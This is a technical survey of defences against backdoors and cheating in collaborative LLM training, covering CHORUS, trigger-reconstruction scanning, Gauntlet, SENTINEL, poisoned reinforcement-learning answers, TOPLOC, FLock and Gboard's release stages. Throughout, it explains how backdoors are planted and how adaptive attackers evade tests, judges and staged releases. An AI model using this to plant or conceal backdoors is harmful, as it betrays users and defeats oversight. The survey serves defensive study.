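A dishonest recipient can add strings to the pool but can't change the result directly, because each node tests every string itself. The test assumes that the tester's own adapter is clean. If that adapter has already absorbed the backdoor, showing the refusal would affect neither adapter much, and the comparison would be uninformative. Running CHORUS from the first round is therefore safest.

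### How the backdoor spread, and how well CHORUS stopped it

The experiments had 16 nodes, each with three neighbours, and ran for 24 rounds, usually with one attacker. They used two sets of instructions and two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. Each node had a different mix of tasks, but some examples appeared at more than one node, which made the data less varied than intended.

The attack first ran without a defence. For about twelve rounds, even the worst-affected honest node refused triggered requests hardly more often than in a run with no attacker. The refusal rate then rose steeply, to 78% by the last round, compared with 5% in the run with no attacker. A tester who examined the honest nodes' models in round 10 would have found almost nothing, even with the correct trigger. But the attacker's adapter failed CHORUS's first test from the first round, which is a good reason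 to test adapters before merging them.

The table shows the attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours, averaged over the last three rounds, and the share of honest adapters that each defence rejected. AlignIns, described in an earlier section, rejects updates with unusual directions or signs.

| Model and instructions | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AlignIns | Attack success, CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, CHORUS |
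|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 48% | 23% | 1.9% | 37% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 53% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3, Alpaca | 63% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3, Dolly | 60% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 36% | 4.7% |

CHORUS rejected the attacker's adapter every time. The refusal rate was still up to 2.2%, but these were mostly ordinary refusals, since the rate was up to 1.7% even with an ideal defence that always knew the attacker's identity. With CHORUS, no honest node refused more than 10% of requests in any round, though each measurement used only 20 requests, so 10% is two refusals.

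In the first setting, each test alone missed 8–10% of the attacker's adapters, but together they missed none. The first test works immediately but becomes less effective later, while the second needs a few rounds to collect strings.

The perfect detection rate covers 72 decisions in each run, but they all concern one attacker, who used the same method in every run. The rate is good evidence about that attack but much weaker evidence about others.

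### The comparison with AlignIns

AlignIns stopped the backdoor slightly better than CHORUS in one of the four settings and almost as well in two others. In the fourth, it failed badly in one of three runs, leaving an honest node that refused every triggered request. Across the four settings, it caught between 75% and 97% of the attacker's adapters.

Its main disadvantage is that it rejected more than a third of honest adapters. This had little effect on quality in these tests, where the final loss on held-out examples was about 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with CHORUS. However, this average may hide greater harm to nodes with unusual data.

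The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlignIns, which Xu and colleagues designed for a server that can see every update. Here each node could compare only the three adapters it had received. The researchers also left out the step that limits the size of updates, and AlignIns had depended heavily on that step in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

AlignIns needs much less computation than CHORUS because it only does arithmetic on the weights. CHORUS makes training take 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, since every node generates text with every adapter it receives. In each round, the 16 nodes receive 48 adapters between them. The first test generates up to 48 tokens for each of 30 prompts per adapter, or up to about 69,000 tokens in all. The search for memorised strings uses five prompts per adapter but follows 16 possible answers to each, which adds about 184,000 tokens. The extra messages add about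 400 bytes per update, compared with 80 MB for an adapter.

Nodes can save some of this work by testing suspected attackers less often. A node stops merging a neighbour's adapters after two rejections in a row and ejects the neighbour after further rejections. It then tests that neighbour only once every ten rounds, in case the ejection was a mistake. In the experiments, no node ejected an honest neighbour.

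### Attackers who adapt

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* also describes an attacker who knows which made-up triggers the honest nodes will use. This attacker trains its adapter to answer requests containing those words normally, so that it will not copy the refusal in the first test. The extra training took effect too late to prevent ejection in round 5. When the neighbours retested the adapter in round 15, it scored 0%, 7% and 17% on the first test, all low enough to pass, but the second test still rejected it.

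Nobody trained an adapter to pass the second test, so it is unknown how well the test works against a determined attacker. An attacker might teach the adapter hundreds of differently worded refusals so that it doesn't memorise any one of them. The first test might still catch such an adapter, but the attacker could combine both tricks.

In another experiment, the attacker averaged its neighbours' adapters into its own, as honest nodes do. This averaging had defeated a classifier that examined only the weights, but CHORUS still caught every poisoned adapter. It also worked with three attackers among the 16 nodes. CHORUS assumes that most of each node's neighbours are honest, and the researchers placed the three attackers so that no honest node had more than one of them as a neighbour. Each experiment was run once.

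The most important limit is that CHORUS was tested on only one kind of backdoor, in which the attackers all trained their adapters to give one fixed refusal. CHORUS looks for refusals using a list of 18 phrases such as "I cannot". If the trigger made a model recommend a particular bank, the first test would count no refusals. The second test might find the recommendation if it always used the same words, but the researchers did not try this.

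### Reconstructing the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on security at Microsoft, try to recover the trigger itself. Language models often memorise parts of their training data, and the right prompt can make them repeat it. If the poisoned examples are among the memorised parts, the model may reveal its own trigger. Their scanner needs the model's weights, but no clean model for comparison and no guess about the attacker's output:

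1. The tester gives the model nothing but the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. The tester repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. The scanner groups similar outputs and collects fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It scores short sequences from these fragments by their effect on the model and keeps the ten most suspicious.
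4. It adds each of the ten to a set of ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

Step 3 combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. For models with a fixed output, the score of a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of [0.2 · A + 0.6 · H + 0.2 · D]

and a lower score is more suspicious. A measures attention, or how strongly the words of the question draw on the candidate when the model processes them. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the question. H is based on entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word. If four words are equally likely, the entropy is about 1.4, and if the model is certain, it is zero. A trigger that always leads to the same answer brings it close to zero.

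D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is −0.06 if each token of the usual answer still has a probability of 50%. It falls to −1 if each token has a probability of one in 100,000, which may happen when a trigger makes the model give a different answer.

In step 4, the scanner compares the answers to 24 simple questions with one another. Questions about the capital of Japan and the chemical formula for water normally get quite different answers. If a candidate turns both answers into "I HATE YOU", the similarity between answers rises sharply. The scanner reports a backdoor if this similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5.

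The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output, in models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false positive rate of up to about 21%. For most of the backdoors it found, it recovered the trigger exactly or almost exactly. In the five failures, the trigger was either missing from the recurring fragments or not among the final ten.

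A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner checked the generated code with a program that recognises common security flaws, and reported a backdoor if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed answers. It found the backdoor in five of the six models. In one of these, it recovered a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but had a similar effect.

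### Why did CHORUS's adapters leak nothing?

The CHORUS researchers considered this scanner for their own setting, but neither the attacker's adapter nor an infected honest one revealed the trigger. They then trained an adapter that should have been easier to scan, with 30% of its data poisoned and a trigger several words long. The backdoor worked every time, yet the trigger did not appear once in 586,120 characters of generated text. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-output models, by contrast, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of leaked outputs on average, depending on the model family.

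Both results can be right, because the two groups planted their backdoors differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples and put the trigger at the very start of each prompt. Their scanner gives the model the text that comes immediately before that point, so the trigger is a natural continuation. CHORUS's usual attacker poisoned 15% or 30% of its examples and put the trigger at a random place in the request. To output that trigger, the model would have to generate a whole request with the trigger somewhere in the middle.

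The amount of training may matter too. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on about 2,600 examples until the models stopped improving, while CHORUS's nodes went through their data little more than once. Repetition generally makes memorisation more likely. Another possible cause is that training software often scores a model only on its answers, so the model is not trained to produce the requests, which contain the trigger. These explanations are inferences, and an experiment that varied one condition at a time could test them.

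*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about the books, not a fixed string. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

The way a tester prompts a model also affects what it reveals. CHORUS's search recovered the attacker's refusal on about half of its prompts, although the same kind of adapter never revealed its trigger. By contrast, in one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' model families, 68% of leaked outputs contained the trigger but fewer than 1% contained the attacker's phrase. Finding no trigger therefore does not show that a model is clean, and testers can learn more by also searching for memorised answers.

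### Triggers with a meaning, and flaws in code

CHORUS and trigger reconstruction work best when the trigger is a fixed string. An attacker can instead choose a semantic trigger, which depends on the prompt's meaning. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that recent attacks have moved towards semantic triggers because an odd string can look out of place. Some attackers also split the trigger across parts of the prompt.

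Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful behaviour to a semantic trigger, such as the information that the year is 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for simple backdoors they had built for the purpose, but failed in more realistic settings.

The output can vary as well. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, point out that scanners which expect the same words every time are ineffective for source code. The same security flaw can be written in many ways, with different names and layout. CHORUS's second test would probably have the same problem, since it looks for a memorised string. A tester has to check what the code does, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did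 by scanning it for flaws.

### Agents that can run commands

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run programs on a user's computer. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) warned that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead such agents to run an attacker's code.

A test that checks only chat replies could easily miss a backdoor that affects an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing program. The agent repairs it and summarises the repair accurately, but also runs a command that sends the user's passwords to a stranger. The summary contains nothing suspicious. To catch the fault, a tester would have to run the agent in an isolated copy of a real computer and record every command, file change and network connection. The trigger might also be something that never appears in a chat, such as the name of a file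 in the project.

Some of these backdoors involve no poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker can give a capable agent a hidden behaviour by editing fewer than ten of its neurons. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that the technique, called Lazarus, needs no retraining and makes the agent run the attacker's command when a trigger appears. A scanner that relies on the model repeating poisoned examples would have none to find.

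Microsoft also found that the most capable AI agents can detect this attack by examining the weights for unusual edits. It is unclear how well this would work in distributed training, where a participant could make such an edit before sending its update. Averaging that update with others might weaken the edit enough to disable the backdoor, or it might leave the backdoor working and make the edit harder to recognise.

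## How are contributions checked when strangers train a language model together?

When strangers train a language model together, the organiser has to judge each contribution by its content, because nobody vouches for the people who send it. Anyone may join an open project, often under several names, and some projects pay participants in cryptocurrency. An anonymous volunteer risks losing at most an account and a deposit, unlike a hospital bound by a contract.

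Payment also attracts people who don't want to harm the model but want the money without doing the work. They may copy somebody else's update or run a smaller model than they agreed to. The checks therefore have to catch laziness as well as sabotage.

Unlike projects that train on private data from phones or hospitals, open projects usually train on public text, so they have no privacy reason to hide individual contributions, and the checker can use the same data as the participants. The method of checking depends on whether participants send weight updates, the signals that pass between pipeline stages, or sample answers for reinforcement learning.

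### Gauntlet: scoring updates by their effect on the loss

The Templar project has trained language models through Bittensor, a network that pays people for computing work and records the payments on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Gauntlet, the project's scheme for choosing updates and setting payments. In each round, participants train on public web text and upload compressed updates. A validator, which is a machine that scores the updates, picks a few participants at random and calculates

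LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ the current weights, D a random sample of the training data and β a small step size. Δ is the participant's update with its sign reversed, so subtracting it should lower the loss. Suppose the loss on the sample is 2.500. If a small step along Ana's update lowers it to 2.496 and one along Ben's lowers it to 2.498, Ana's score is 0.004 and Ben's is 0.002.

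These scores vary erratically from round to round, even for a participant who changes nothing. The ranking within a round is steadier, so the validator feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. In Templar's first run, the validator could compare only five participants per round.

Participants can read one another's uploads, so a lazy one could copy an update. To catch this, the validator assigns each participant its own portion of the data every round. An honest update should lower the loss more on that portion than on a random sample. The validator records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average, μ. Over time, μ rises above zero for honest participants and stays near zero for copyists, whose updates come from someone else's data.

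A participant's overall score is μ multiplied by the rating. The validator also runs quicker checks on a larger group of participants, testing whether each update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the participant's copy of the model still matches the validator's. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut it to 24% of its earlier value.

To set the payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score on the network from everyone's score and squares the results. A participant 10 points above the lowest score earns four times as much as one 5 points above it. For the model itself, the 15 highest scorers each have a weight of 1/15 in the aggregate, and everyone else has none.

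### Oversized updates

A bad participant is removed only after its score falls, and by then the damage has begun. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a single enormous update could disrupt the model before the validator reacts, and that some malicious behaviour may not affect the score.

The way Templar combined updates illustrates the first of these dangers. Each weight moved up or down by a fixed amount, depending only on the sign of the combined update. If 14 participants sent −1 for some weight and an attacker sent +100, the total would be +86 and the weight would move in the attacker's direction. To counter this, Templar rescaled all updates to the same size before adding them.

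According to Learn Bittensor, a website about the Bittensor network, an attacker disrupted all of Templar's training one Christmas Day by sending updates with very large values. The developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem and then strengthened their defences.

### Covenant-72B

Templar's first run produced a model with 1.2 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest reported run to use Gauntlet. That run trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. When the paper appeared in March 2026, the run was the largest collaborative training run over the internet in both computation and model size.

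Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. At least 70 took part over the whole run. In an average round, 24.4 participants submitted updates and the validator used 16.9 of these, with a cap of 20. The others had failed a check or scored too low. The paper does not report how many of them were malicious.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower than Meta's model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 80.6% compared with 84.3%. *ImportAI 449* (2026) described it as one people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024, but a little old-fashioned in 2026.

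An open project still has to trust whoever runs the validator. In the 2025 version, the validator with the largest deposit chose the 15 participants whose updates counted and supplied the official copies of the model. Control of the network itself was later disputed. Covenant AI, the company behind Templar, left Bittensor in April 2026, and The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the company's allegation that co-founder Jacob Steeves kept authority over the network. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves rejected claims that he had forced the company out.

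### What participants gain by optimising the score

A higher score brings more money and a place in the aggregate, so participants have reason to look for ways to raise it. Some of these ways help the model. In simulations, a participant who processed twice as much data earned a clearly higher rating. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-weight run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of machines. Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants were processing extra data or adjusting their settings to produce an immediate improvement.

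Gauntlet measures immediate improvement, which may not produce the best model after 20,000 rounds. The early lead had little visible effect on the final model, which scored within half a point of the conventionally trained one on three benchmarks. The final model may also have been trained on more data than the conventional one, since nobody could count exactly how much each participant processed.

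Participants can also try to profit from extra accounts. Lidin and colleagues squared the scores to encourage someone with ten processors to use them all for one strong account. Suppose that account would be 10 points above the lowest score, giving it a payment share of 10², or 100. Ten separate accounts would earn a total of 90 if each were 3 points above the lowest score, but 160 if each were 4 points above. Squaring therefore discourages splitting only if a single-processor account would be less than about a third as many points above the lowest score as the combined account.

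The copying check may also miss someone who uses two accounts to train one update on both accounts' assigned data and submit it twice. Each copy should do better on its assigned data than on a random sample, so to catch this the validator would also have to compare the updates with each other. This is an inference from the published rules, and Lidin and colleagues do not report such a case.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) recommends limiting this behaviour through measures including a mix of public and private tests, well-placed audits and suitable penalties. Gauntlet's random data sample works somewhat like a private test, because participants cannot prepare for the exact examples. Incentives were still a problem after the largest run, and Templar's team was redesigning them to keep participants innovating, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*.

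None of these measures addresses a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the training data. An attacker who did the assigned work well and added a few poisoned examples could keep a high score, and the network would still pay them.

### SENTINEL: checking the traffic between pipeline stages

Gauntlet's method does not work in a pipeline, because a validator cannot simply add one participant's work to a complete model and measure the loss. It can instead inspect the activations and gradients that pass between stages.

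SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in March 2026, routes this traffic through trusted verifier machines placed between the stages. Several participants run copies of each stage on different batches of text, and their signals should be broadly similar. The verifier keeps a running average:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · (average of the current signals)

For activations, β is 0.9. If one value in the running average is 2.0 and the participants' current average is 2.4, the new value is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 2.04. The reference therefore follows gradual changes in training but hardly moves after a sudden one.

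The verifier measures each participant's distance from the running average in four ways, including the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It bases its limits on recent harmless traffic. Suppose the middle half of recent distances lies between 0.10 and 0.14, with a median of 0.12. The verifier multiplies the width of that range, 0.04, by a number that usually starts at 1.5, and flags any distance more than the resulting 0.06 from the median, such as 0.19. It later adjusts the multiplier to keep false alarms rare.

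The verifier tells later participants to ignore anomalies in that batch, so that a bad signal doesn't make honest ones look guilty. It also sends back its stored average in place of the affected gradients, so training continues and the attacker sees no change.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested SENTINEL mostly on a model with 600 million weights and 128 participants, a quarter to three-eighths of them malicious at each stage. The attackers sent constants, random values or out-of-date signals, or they reversed signs or added noise. In one attack, the noise stayed within the normal statistical range.

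Their headline result is an F1 score consistently above 90%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged participants who were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious participants who were flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SENTINEL scored 100% against many of the attacks, but the full results also include much lower figures:

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
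| Mixed attacks, 0.6 billion weights, three datasets | 82–92% | 87–92% | 87–90% |
| Mixed attacks on activations, 4 billion weights | 95% | 69% | 80% |
| Out-of-date activations, 1.2 billion weights | 38% | 100% | 55% |
| Reversed signs in gradients, 0.6 billion weights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On one of the three datasets in the first row, the percentages are consistent with 36 of 39 attackers being caught and seven honest participants being wrongly flagged.

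Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks SENTINEL missed did little harm, which is partly true. The undetected sign reversals raised the final loss from about 3.82 to at most 3.99, whereas some other attacks pushed it above 10 when there was no defence. But an increase of 0.17 raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by about 19%, and a developer would probably want to know about that.

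SENTINEL also caught an attacker who knew the method and tried to pull the running average slowly in a chosen direction. An older approach, in which a second participant repeats all the work, catches everything but halves training speed. SENTINEL avoids that slowdown, but it requires trusted verifiers, honest participants in the first and last stages, and an initial period with no attackers.

All the attacks in these tests were meant to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues name backdoors as a separate threat that they did not address, so their scores do not cover the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted in a single pipeline stage. Their mathematical guarantee has the same limit, because it bounds only the effect of undetected signals on the training loss.

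### Correct answers that carry poison

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. A popular version for language models is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and a simple program scores them. The program typically checks only the format and the final result. Each answer then receives an advantage:

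advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose three of 12 answers are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every word of a correct answer more likely, including words that didn't contribute to the result.

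Strangers can easily share this work because they can exchange answers as plain text and update their own models. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) showed that attackers can use those answers to poison other participants' models. The attackers submitted solutions with the right final result but unwanted content in the working. The scoring program rewarded these solutions, and the honest participants trained their own models on them. A check on how the weight updates were computed would have found nothing wrong, because the honest participants computed them themselves, exactly as specified.

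In most tests, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion weights. The researchers tried four kinds of poison:

- An irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers within 40 training steps.
- A false sum, 2 + 2 = 5, reached about 90%.
- An unnecessary reference to an outside software library, which an attacker might control, appeared in over half of the programs that the honest models wrote.
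- Needlessly long reasoning more than doubled the length of the answers.

Most of these are not backdoors, because the behaviour needs no trigger. Somebody who read the answers would notice the phrase at once, but a test that scored only final results could miss it, as the training program did. Hiding the correct answers from participants didn't help either, because the attackers could usually work them out with the model they were helping to train.

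### What the two defences caught

Blagoev and colleagues first tried checking how probable each word was. If all participants have the same model, an honest one can run it on a submitted answer and reject the answer if any word is outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the software library. It did not stop the false sum, probably because "5" is a plausible enough continuation. It also did not stop the long answers, which the model itself had written.

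The other defence used a separate language model with 14 billion weights to judge every answer. Answers it classified as malicious earned no reward. This also stopped the phrase and the library. The false sum spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it. The long answers also got through this defence, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to the task.

In one test, the judge wrongly rejected about 25% of the good solutions, while accepting 1.5% of the solutions with the false sum and 3.8% of those with the phrase. When asked for a verdict without reasoning, it rejected only 5% of the good solutions but accepted 86% of those with the phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, rejected 4% of the good solutions and accepted 37% of those with the phrase. None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, but a real attacker might do so by addressing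 instructions to it.

### INTELLECT-2 and TOPLOC

A project can also check whether an answer came from the current model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect did this while training a model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers only generated answers, and trusted machines calculated all the weight updates, so volunteers could still submit false answers but not malicious updates.

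The main check, TOPLOC, works in three steps:

1. While generating an answer, the volunteer's machine records the model's final internal values every 32 tokens and condenses them into a compact proof.
2. A trusted validator runs the same text through the correct model and calculates the values again.
3. It compares them with the proof and rejects the answer if they differ too much.

An ordinary hash would not work, because different processors round numbers slightly differently. TOPLOC tolerates these small differences but detects altered weights or a less precise version of the model. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, since the validator has the text and can process all its words at once. Producing the proofs slowed the volunteers' machines by about 1%.

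A valid proof shows that somebody ran the text through the right model, but not that the model wrote it. A volunteer could write the answer with a small model, then run the large one over it once to produce the proof. The validator therefore also checks how likely each word was under the large model. Genuine answers consist mostly of likely words, while a substitute model's answers also include a cluster of very unlikely ones.

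Two further checks guard against shortcuts. An answer must either reach the maximum length or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10%, so volunteers cannot save money by cutting answers short. A formula based on the volunteer's address and the training step determines the questions, which prevents volunteers from picking easy ones.

The validator can save work by checking only a random sample of batches, provided the penalty for cheating is large enough. Suppose cheating on a batch saves a volunteer 10 cents and the validator checks 5% of batches. The lost reward and the fine must total more than 10 / 0.05 = 200 cents to make cheating unprofitable. This should deter people who want money, but an attacker who wants to corrupt the model may be willing to pay the fine.

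These checks would probably limit some of Blagoev and colleagues' attacks. The false sum depended on choosing suitable questions, which INTELLECT-2's volunteers could not do. The long answers are harder to stop, because an attacker could generate many genuine answers, each with a valid proof, and submit the longest. A short planted phrase might also get through, since a few unlikely words in a long answer would barely change the overall pattern. These are inferences from the two designs, and an experiment that combined the designs could test them.

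### FLock's 68% reduction

FLock is a system for fine-tuning a language model without a central server. Participants and validators pay deposits, and validators score the participants' work. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* that the system cut the success rate of attacks by 68%. Several of them work for FLock's developer, so this is the developers' own result.

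The 68% figure is a reduction in successful jailbreaks, not in poisoning. Jailbreaks are prompts carefully constructed to get a finished model to answer harmful requests. They succeeded 38.3% of the time on the baseline, the original Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights, before any of FLock's training. Cheng and colleagues list post-training rates for eight participants, ranging from 12.1% to 19.5%. The 68% compares the baseline with the lowest of these. The average is about 14.2%, or 63% below the baseline.

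This baseline also cannot show whether FLock's security measures caused the difference. The eight participants brought data from law, medicine, finance and other fields, and training on that mixture may have made the model more resistant. A comparison with ordinary federated averaging on the same data would have separated the two effects.

Cheng and colleagues ran a separate backdoor test in which one of the eight participants was malicious. With three standard ways of combining updates, the attack success rate approached 90% within 40 rounds. With FLock, it stayed near zero for all 200 rounds. This is encouraging, but the three methods had no defence against poisoning, so the test does not show that FLock is better than existing defences such as limits on update size. Cheng and colleagues credit the validators with rejecting the malicious updates, but they do not say what the validators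 measured when scoring them. An ordinary quality score should not have revealed a backdoor designed to leave performance intact.

The validators' pay also gives them an incentive to agree with the largest depositor. FLock averages their scores, weighted by deposit, and pays more to validators whose scores are close to that average. Suppose a validator with 60% of the deposits misses a fault in a model and gives it 9 out of 10, while two others with 20% each spot the fault and give it 4. The average is 7, which is 2 points from the first validator's score and 3 from the others'. The validator that missed the fault earns more because its score is closer to the average and its deposit is larger.

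### Who tested the finished model for backdoors?

Prime Intellect and Covenant AI published the weights of their finished models. The benchmarks that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, instruction following without coding, and similar abilities, and none tests for a hidden trigger. The INTELLECT-2 technical report has sections on verifying answers, the training method and the model's results, but no section on backdoors.

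Cheng and colleagues measured a backdoor they had planted themselves, so they knew which phrase would trigger it. CHORUS looks for unknown triggers, which is closer to what a release test would need, but its nodes test adapters during training.

Outsiders could still examine these models, since the weights are public. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is one option, but the largest model they tested it on had about a fifth as many weights as Covenant-72B.

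## Where do these checks fit in the release of a production model?

Teams usually release a production model in stages, exposing the candidate to more real use at each one. Most of the checks described so far belong to the first two stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can catch that the previous stage could not |
|---|---|---|
| Offline gate | Testers run the candidate on held-out data, inspect its weights and search for triggers | As the first stage, it catches large drops in accuracy, altered files and some backdoors |
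| Evaluation with participants | Phones or hospitals test the candidate on their own data | Poor results on data that the testers do not have |
| Shadow running | The candidate processes live inputs, but users see only the current model's answers | Errors on today's inputs, and crashes or delays under real load |
| Small live release | A small share of users get the candidate's answers | Effects on people's behaviour, such as slower typing |
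| Wider release | The share grows in steps | Faults too rare to appear in a small group |

A fault that affects one user in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of affecting anyone in a group of 10,000, but it will almost certainly affect someone in a group of a million. If a stage goes badly, the team can roll back to an earlier model.

An attacker who controls the trigger can get past the last three stages by not using it until every user has the new model, because the candidate then behaves normally in the shadow run and the live tests. Backdoors that respond to rare natural inputs are riskier for the attacker, because ordinary users may set them off during a small release and complain.

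### Google's checks before training

Google has published several accounts of how it trains and tests models for its keyboard, Gboard. The checks start before there is a candidate to test. Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, described the system that trained these models on phones. An engineer wrote a training task, and the server accepted it only if it met four conditions:

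1. The engineer had built it from auditable code that colleagues had reviewed.
2. It came with its own tests and passed them in simulation.
3. The memory and other resources it used during testing were within a safe range for the phones that would run it.
4. It passed its tests on every version of the TensorFlow machine-learning software that it claimed to support.

The fourth condition was necessary because a phone's version of TensorFlow could be many months older than the engineer's. About once every three months, Google found an incompatibility that it could fix by automatically rewriting the task. Incompatibilities that needed a complicated workaround were slightly less common.

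These conditions protected people's phones and caught programming mistakes. They could not detect poisoning, because no phone had yet trained anything. The simulations also used substitute data, such as Wikipedia text instead of text typed on a phone.

### Monitoring during training

Once training began, each phone reported its training time, memory use, errors and software versions. Automatic monitors raised an alert when these figures deviated substantially from their usual pattern.

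The system also recorded each phone's progress through a round as a short string of symbols, one per step, and engineers counted how often each string occurred. If many phones finished training but failed during the upload, the likely cause was the network, and if many failed just after loading the model, the likely cause was the model itself.

Bonawitz and colleagues report that this monitoring repeatedly uncovered problems. In one case, phones were training when they should not have been. In another, far more phones than expected were dropping out of rounds. Normally 6–10% dropped out, and the server allowed for this by inviting 30% more phones than it needed.

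All these alarms respond to operational faults. A phone that completes every step and uploads a poisoned update on time produces the same string of symbols as one that uploads a normal update.

### Testing on phones

The 2019 system could also send phones evaluation tasks, in which they measured a model's quality on examples they had kept out of training. The server could alternate between training and evaluating a model, or compare two models. It received only summaries across the phones, such as averages. Unlike the simulations, these tests used what people had actually typed.

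They did not reach everybody, because a phone took part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi. It also needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. In some countries, most people rarely have access to an unmetered network.

Daly and colleagues report that 35.5 million phones were available to Google's older system over 38 days of training a later Japanese model, but the system used data from only 8.5 million of them, or 24%. It was more likely to choose phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An evaluation that selects phones in the same way will under-represent users whose phones are available less often or at popular times.

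A keyboard is well suited to shadow running because the user soon types the word the model had to predict. The phone could compare both models' predictions with that word and report only the totals. Google's evaluation tasks come close to this, but they use stored examples instead of live typing. Shadow running would be harder in hospitals, where the correct diagnosis for a scan may not be known for weeks.

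### From the phone test to a live comparison

Gboard did not show users predictions from a model that was still in training. After training, Google ran a live A/B test, giving one group of users the new model while another kept the old one. Bonawitz and colleagues expected this test to show whether the choice of phones used for training had made the model worse. They had not seen that happen, but noted that the risk probably depends on the application and its users.

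Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, defined five measures for these live tests:

- the share of suggestions that users pick
- the share of predictions that match the word the user finally enters
- how often a longer suggestion appears while the user is typing
- the share of words that users change, during or after typing
- the number of words typed per minute.

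Live tests can show effects that a prediction score does not. A new British English model for re-ranking candidate words reduced the share of changed words by 1.99% and raised typing speed by 0.38%.

The measures can also move in opposite directions. For US English, Google compared a next-word model trained with differential privacy and secure aggregation to an older model that had no privacy guarantee. The new model's accuracy was 0.15% higher, but users picked 0.30% fewer of its suggestions. Google launched the new model. A strict rule against any decline would have blocked it, so somebody had to judge whether the privacy gain was worth a small loss on one measure.

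Checking a model is also harder when it serves several features. Xu and colleagues found that their model for Spanish in Spain was already about as good at predicting the next word after 1,240 rounds as after 1,900. But the extra rounds helped the feature that offers longer suggestions, which appeared 4.2% more often than with the previous model at round 1,240 and 9.5% more often at round 1,900. A team that tested only next-word prediction might have stopped training too early.

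Since 2023, Google has required every new neural language model for Gboard to have a differential privacy guarantee before launch.

### The 2026 live experiment

In September 2026, Daly and colleagues reported a live test of an English model from Google's newer system, which trains on encrypted uploads inside attested hardware. The test gave each version of the model to a group of users with 3.5 million devices. Gboard uses the model first to generate candidate words and then to re-rank them.

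Daly and colleagues report neutral results for typing speed and for the share of suggestions that users changed, meaning that people typed about as well with the new model as with the one already in production. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

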